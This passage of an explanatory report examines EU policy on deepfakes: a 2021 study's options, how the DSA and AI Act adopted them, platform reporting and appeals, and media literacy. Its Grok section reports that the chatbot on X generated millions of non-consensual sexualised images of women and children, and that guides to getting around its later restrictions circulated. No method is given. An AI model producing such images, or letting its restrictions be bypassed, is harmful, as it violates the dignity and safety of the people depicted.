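The third data protection option was to add voice and facial data to the GDPR's special categories, which have stronger protection. These categories already include biometric data, but only when someone uses it to identify a person uniquely, and a deepfake imitates a person's face without identifying the person. The AI Act could not settle any of the three options because, with narrow exceptions, it leaves the GDPR unchanged. For intimate deepfakes, however, the Omnibus requires explicit consent, the same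 form of consent the GDPR requires for special categories.

The study also called for a common European approach to personality rights, above all the right to one's own image, because the same deepfake can lead to different judgments in different countries. The Omnibus did not create one, and its recitals leave remedies for violations of image, privacy and dignity to national law. A strong image right could also conflict with satire. In March 2025, a group of German artists and other celebrities started a petition to ban deepfakes of real people made without their consent, even in satire and political communication. More than 300,000 people had signed it by June.

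The team suggested a "data codicil", similar to an organ donor's declaration, in which people would state how others may use their data after their death. They also suggested that the EU's network on electronic identification advise judges on disputes about whether recorded evidence is genuine.

### Jahnel's project on young victims

Most of these options rest on assumptions about what victims need, but little is known about how victims respond to deepfakes. Jahnel's project DEEP-PRISMA, which began in February 2026, is meant to study this. According to KIT, her team will conduct a broad survey of schoolchildren and young adults about victims' responses, such as taking legal action, seeking psychological help or changing their online behavior. The researchers will then invite young people to moderated discussions and use the results to develop an "action kit" for schools and youth workers.

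Dana Mahr, a member of the team, said the kit could show pupils how to preserve evidence, where to find advice and what legal options they have. It could therefore provide some of the same help as the support bodies that the study proposed, but it cannot represent a victim in court or make a platform hand over data.

The survey may also improve the figures used in the debate. Jahnel cites studies that found about 98 per cent of deepfakes are pornographic and 99 per cent of those show women or girls, but she cautions that exact figures are hard to establish because so many cases go unreported. Madeira and Albrecht also doubt the reliability of the few existing studies.

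Germany's research ministry is funding DEEP-PRISMA for three years. The partners include a law department at the University of Kassel and the Fraunhofer institute where Karaboga worked when he co-wrote the 2021 study. They will examine how well the AI Act and the DSA work in practice and recommend improvements.

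## What did the study ask of platforms and audiences?

In an October 2021 press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, Jahnel said that rules on the use of deepfakes "have to start with internet platforms and media companies" because a fake cannot sway public opinion until someone spreads it. The study's seven circulation options apply this reasoning to platforms and other online intermediaries, but none of them places a duty on broadcasters or newspapers.

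The team wrote all seven options for the DSA, which the EU adopted in October 2022. It requires every company that stores users' content to accept reports of illegal material. Online platforms, unless they are small firms, must also offer appeals. "Very large" platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must also assess and reduce the risks that their services create for society.

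### Detecting deepfakes and fake accounts

One option was to require platforms to have deepfake detection software, so that they could label what they found. The researchers mentioned upload filters, which check content before it appears, as an alternative. Such a filter might blur every face until the person shown gives consent. The researchers warned that filters can become too restrictive and limit free expression. For example, a face-blurring filter would also blur faces in genuine footage of a demonstration.

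Article 8 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) rules out a general duty to monitor what users post. Article 35(1)(k) is the law's closest match to the study's option, and it appears in a list of measures that very large platforms may take to reduce risks. As reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, a copy of the law on a compliance firm's website, it covers any "generated or manipulated image, audio or video" that resembles real people, objects, places or events and falsely appears authentic. Platforms can make this content recognisable through "prominent markings". The passage does not mention AI, so it could cover even the slowed-down Pelosi clip.

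Van Huijstee herself wanted a firmer rule. She told the Science Media Hub, a European Parliament service for journalists, that the law should oblige social media platforms to label deepfakes automatically and let uploaders contest the label. She expected this to work better than the EU's voluntary code on disinformation. In the same article, the deepfake researcher Henry Ajder said that existing detectors were not scalable or robust enough for major platforms. One reason, according to the study, is that platforms often compress videos, which can interfere with the traces that detectors use. The machine-readable marks that Article 50 of the AI Act now requires should make automatic labelling easier, but only for content that still carries them.

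The study also suggested that platforms should detect fake accounts and networks of automated accounts, because these help spread deepfakes and disinformation. The DSA has no separate rule on such detection, but the Commission has begun to treat it as part of the duty to reduce risks. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 3 December, concerns scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Some use AI-made images or recordings of public figures who seem to have profited from an investment. The Commission objects that Meta did not study this tactic sufficiently and did too little to detect fake accounts that post such advertisements in bulk.

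Meta can still reply, and a final decision could bring a fine of up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. Among other remedies, the Commission wants Meta to verify its advertisers' identities. That is easier than verifying everyone who posts a video, because advertisers are paying customers, and it lets activists and whistleblowers stay anonymous.

### Reporting and removing a deepfake

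Van Huijstee and colleagues suggested that platforms label the deepfakes they detect, or take down unlabelled ones after a report from a victim or a "trusted flagger", an organisation with recognised expertise. They wanted people to oversee these decisions and platforms to inform the uploader. Reports from the person shown could take priority over others.

The final text of the DSA, from the Council of the EU (2022), requires platforms to handle reports in a "timely, diligent, non-arbitrary and objective manner". A report counts as knowledge of illegal content if a diligent platform could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. A platform that then fails to act may lose its protection from liability. Platforms therefore have a stronger reason to remove obvious sexual abuse than to act on a video that might be lawful satire.

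The law gives priority to reports from trusted flaggers, which are organisations that a national authority has approved, but not to reports from the person shown. A victim who wants faster treatment therefore needs one of these organisations to report the video for her. If she reports it herself, she must normally give her name and email address, although the platform may reveal her identity to the uploader only where strictly necessary.

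Lawmakers also did not adopt the idea of removing deepfakes for lacking a label. Under *Recital 136* of the AI Act, the labelling duty should not influence decisions on whether particular content is illegal. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *The EU's high stakes bet on taming deepfakes*, the main remedy for a deepfake that deceives people but breaks no other law is a label rather than removal. Platforms can still set stricter rules in their terms of use.

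The DSA also sets no fixed deadline for removal. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) contrast this with new US and UK rules that require platforms to remove intimate deepfakes within 48 hours. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 46 women, about one in six of the female members, and four men depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography.

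That figure needs care, because only eight members, all women, had manipulated sexual imagery of them online. Another category covered 22 members whose portrait or biography appeared beside a link to an undressing app. Others appeared only in old search records. The audit's stronger point is that most of the material is on small sites, often based outside the EU, while the DSA's strictest duties apply to the largest platforms.

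The right to report content has been hard to use even on the largest platforms. The European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*, published on 30 November 2026, gives Meta four months to simplify reporting on Facebook and Instagram. Users will reach the reporting tool in two clicks instead of 11 to 20, according to The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026). Meta will also remove messages that suggest consulting a lawyer before filing a report.

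### Appeals and independent review

The study called for an accessible appeal procedure in case a platform wrongly labels or removes something, and the DSA provides one. Users have at least six months to complain, free of charge, whether the platform removed their video or refused to remove someone else's. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints. However, the platform's initial decision, before any complaint, may be fully automatic, which the study team had wanted to prevent for removals. Platforms must tell users when they relied on automation.

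Under Meta's new commitments, people who appeal will be able to explain their case in a text box and attach up to three files. In *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, Ströbele Romero (2026) considers the improvements superficial and points to unjustified account suspensions as a remaining problem.

Van Huijstee and colleagues also proposed independent oversight, because they thought it wrong, from a human rights perspective, for platforms alone to decide what is illegal or harmful. Under Article 21 of the DSA, users can take a dispute to an outside body certified as independent by a national authority. This costs them little or nothing, and the platform pays the fees if the user wins. But the body's decision does not bind the platform, and it may take 90 days, or 180 in very complex cases. The study notes that much of the harm is often done before a deepfake is removed. Outside review is therefore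 more useful to a satirist who wants a lawful video restored than to a person who needs a fake removed quickly.

### Reporting by platforms and slower sharing

Another option would have required platforms to publish information on their deepfake detection systems, the results and the action they take in response. The DSA requires transparency reports, but they cover content moderation as a whole. Trusted flaggers must also publish yearly figures on the types of content they reported and how platforms responded. Neither source can show how many deepfakes circulate, because both count only content that has been detected.

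The last circulation option was to slow the spread of content. The team argued that freedom of expression does not include a right to a large audience. Platforms could limit the size of chat groups, make people pause to reflect before sharing, or restrict micro-targeting. Unlike labels and removal, this option does not require platforms to know which videos are fake, so a pause before sharing also delays accurate news and urgent warnings.

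The DSA does not prescribe any of these measures. The Commission could try to require them through the duties to assess and reduce risks in Articles 34 and 35, which it has already applied to TikTok's design. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) describes preliminary findings from November that TikTok did too little about a feed that keeps recommending similar, potentially harmful videos. Earlier findings dealt with autoplay and endless scrolling. These cases are about mental health and addictive design, so it is unclear whether the same duties could justify a pause before people share a suspected deepfake.

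### The Grok case

The largest test of these duties so far involves Grok, an AI chatbot built into the social network X. In late 2025 and early 2026, users could ask it to undress people in photographs. According to LexisNexis (2026), the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made three million sexualised images of women and children within days.

The European Commission announced a formal investigation on 26 January 2026 in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*. It is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok, including the spread of illegal content and gender-based violence. It is also checking whether X sent the Commission a special risk report before introducing the functions, as the law requires for changes that critically affect a platform's risks.

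In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) finds that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a potential risk. In one report, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle concludes from Grok's legal and technical links with X that it is either part of the platform or a related system, so X should have assessed it, although X might argue that the chatbot is a separate service.

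The study's circulation options would have done little here because they concern existing content, and none requires a platform to assess a new function before launching it. The DSA's text is stronger on this point, but the investigation was still undecided when Vergnolle wrote on 3 December 2026, more than ten months after it began. She asks whether Europe needed the new ban on AI systems for intimate deepfakes or should have enforced the DSA more vigorously. The two laws differ in scope, since the ban also covers undressing apps that have no social network attached.

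The EU has already fined X €120 million under the DSA, but for other breaches, including its misleading blue checkmarks. X is challenging that fine in court with the US government's support, Cook and Chan report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026). The problem with Grok persisted in June. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) describes an investigation by the magazine Wired that found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes on Grok's own website. Grok's developer had announced technical restrictions in January, but guides to getting around them were publicly available.

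### What should people learn?

The audience dimension concerns whether viewers believe a video and share it. Its three options are media literacy, support for journalism, and systems for proving that recordings are genuine. The last overlaps with the marking rules.

Van Huijstee and colleagues wanted media literacy teaching to begin in primary school and continue in professional training, for example for journalists. They also recommended simple habits, such as hanging up on a doubtful phone call and contacting the person through another channel, or checking a suspicious video before sharing it on social media. They pointed to Taiwan as a model because the public there actively helps counter disinformation.

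The researchers conclude that educators should spend less effort on teaching people to spot deepfakes and concentrate on the skills people need to build a trustworthy picture of events when some of the information they receive is false. Van Huijstee told the Science Media Hub that pupils should learn to judge sources using the tools of journalists and fact-checkers.

Makers of deepfakes keep overtaking detection. Many deepfake programs of the time used a generative adversarial network, in which one part produces images and another checks whether they look fake. Each time the second part catches a fake, the first learns what to improve, so a better detector can help to train a program that makes more convincing deepfakes. The team expected that people would eventually be unable to recognise a deepfake video without software, and that any given detector would work only for a limited time. Teaching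 pupils to look for unnatural blinking, for example, may not help them recognise deepfakes made with the next generation of software.

Several cases support the advice. The British energy firm that fell for a clone of a chief executive's voice could have stopped the fraud by calling that executive, however good the imitation was. The parliamentarians who probably met a lookalike of Leonid Volkov may have had no digital flaws to find, but a call to a known contact in Navalny's organisation might have exposed the impostor. These cases show that checking a source can work, but not that lessons make people do it, and the team cite no classroom trial for their advice. Many people shared the Indonesian video despite its Veo watermark, which is a reason for caution about what lessons can achieve.

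Lessons in spotting fakes could also deepen distrust if they teach pupils only to doubt. Van Huijstee and colleagues conclude that deepfakes force society to be more distrustful of all recordings, yet they count the loss of trust among the main harms. They cite research showing that the mere existence of deepfakes makes people doubt true information as well as false. One result, which legal scholars call the "liar's dividend", is that a guilty person can dismiss a genuine recording as a fake. Teaching pupils to check sources is better because it can also give them grounds to believe something. Ajder raised a different concern, that detailed lessons about the technology could encourage some people to try it.

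Teaching audiences to judge what is real does not help much against sexual deepfakes, which do harm even when viewers know they are fake. To reduce that harm, education would have to discourage people from making and sharing the images, which the study's literacy option barely addresses.

The DSA gives media literacy a small role. Its list of possible risk measures includes awareness-raising, marking deepfakes, and tools that help children report abuse or get support. But schools and national governments are responsible for most media literacy work.

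The remaining audience option is for the EU and its member states to keep funding high-quality journalism and a varied media landscape, because people can check a story against reliable sources only if such sources exist. The study does not say how much they should spend or how governments should protect the independence of the media they fund.

### Data, companies and investment

Beyond the five dimensions, the study lists three institutional measures. The first is to collect data systematically on how deepfakes develop, circulate and affect people. It suggests giving this task to the European Digital Media Observatory, a network against disinformation, with help from the EU's cybersecurity agency and the data protection board. The audit by Shultz and colleagues shows why regular data would be useful, since a single search can count names on known websites but cannot show whether the problem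 is growing or whether a new law has reduced it.

The second measure is to protect organisations against fraud. Companies should assess where they rely on a voice, a face or a recording, prepare their staff, and strengthen their identity checks. The study is most specific about passports and identity cards. Applicants can submit a manipulated photograph, so an official should take the picture on the spot with a certified camera. This protects against forgeries that no detector recognises, but every applicant would have to appear in person.

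The third is more research on how to detect, prevent and respond to deepfakes. A related option in the technology dimension is to use Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, to fund AI that prevents or slows deepfake attacks. One technique is to alter a photograph so that deepfake software cannot process it properly. This could protect photographs that people have not yet published, but not copies already online.

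Two further options are for people whom EU platform rules hardly reach. AI researchers and developers could take courses on ethics and the social effects of their systems, including deepfakes. The EU could also share knowledge and technology with developing countries. Based on a report by Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the researchers expected deepfakes to do more damage there than in richer countries.
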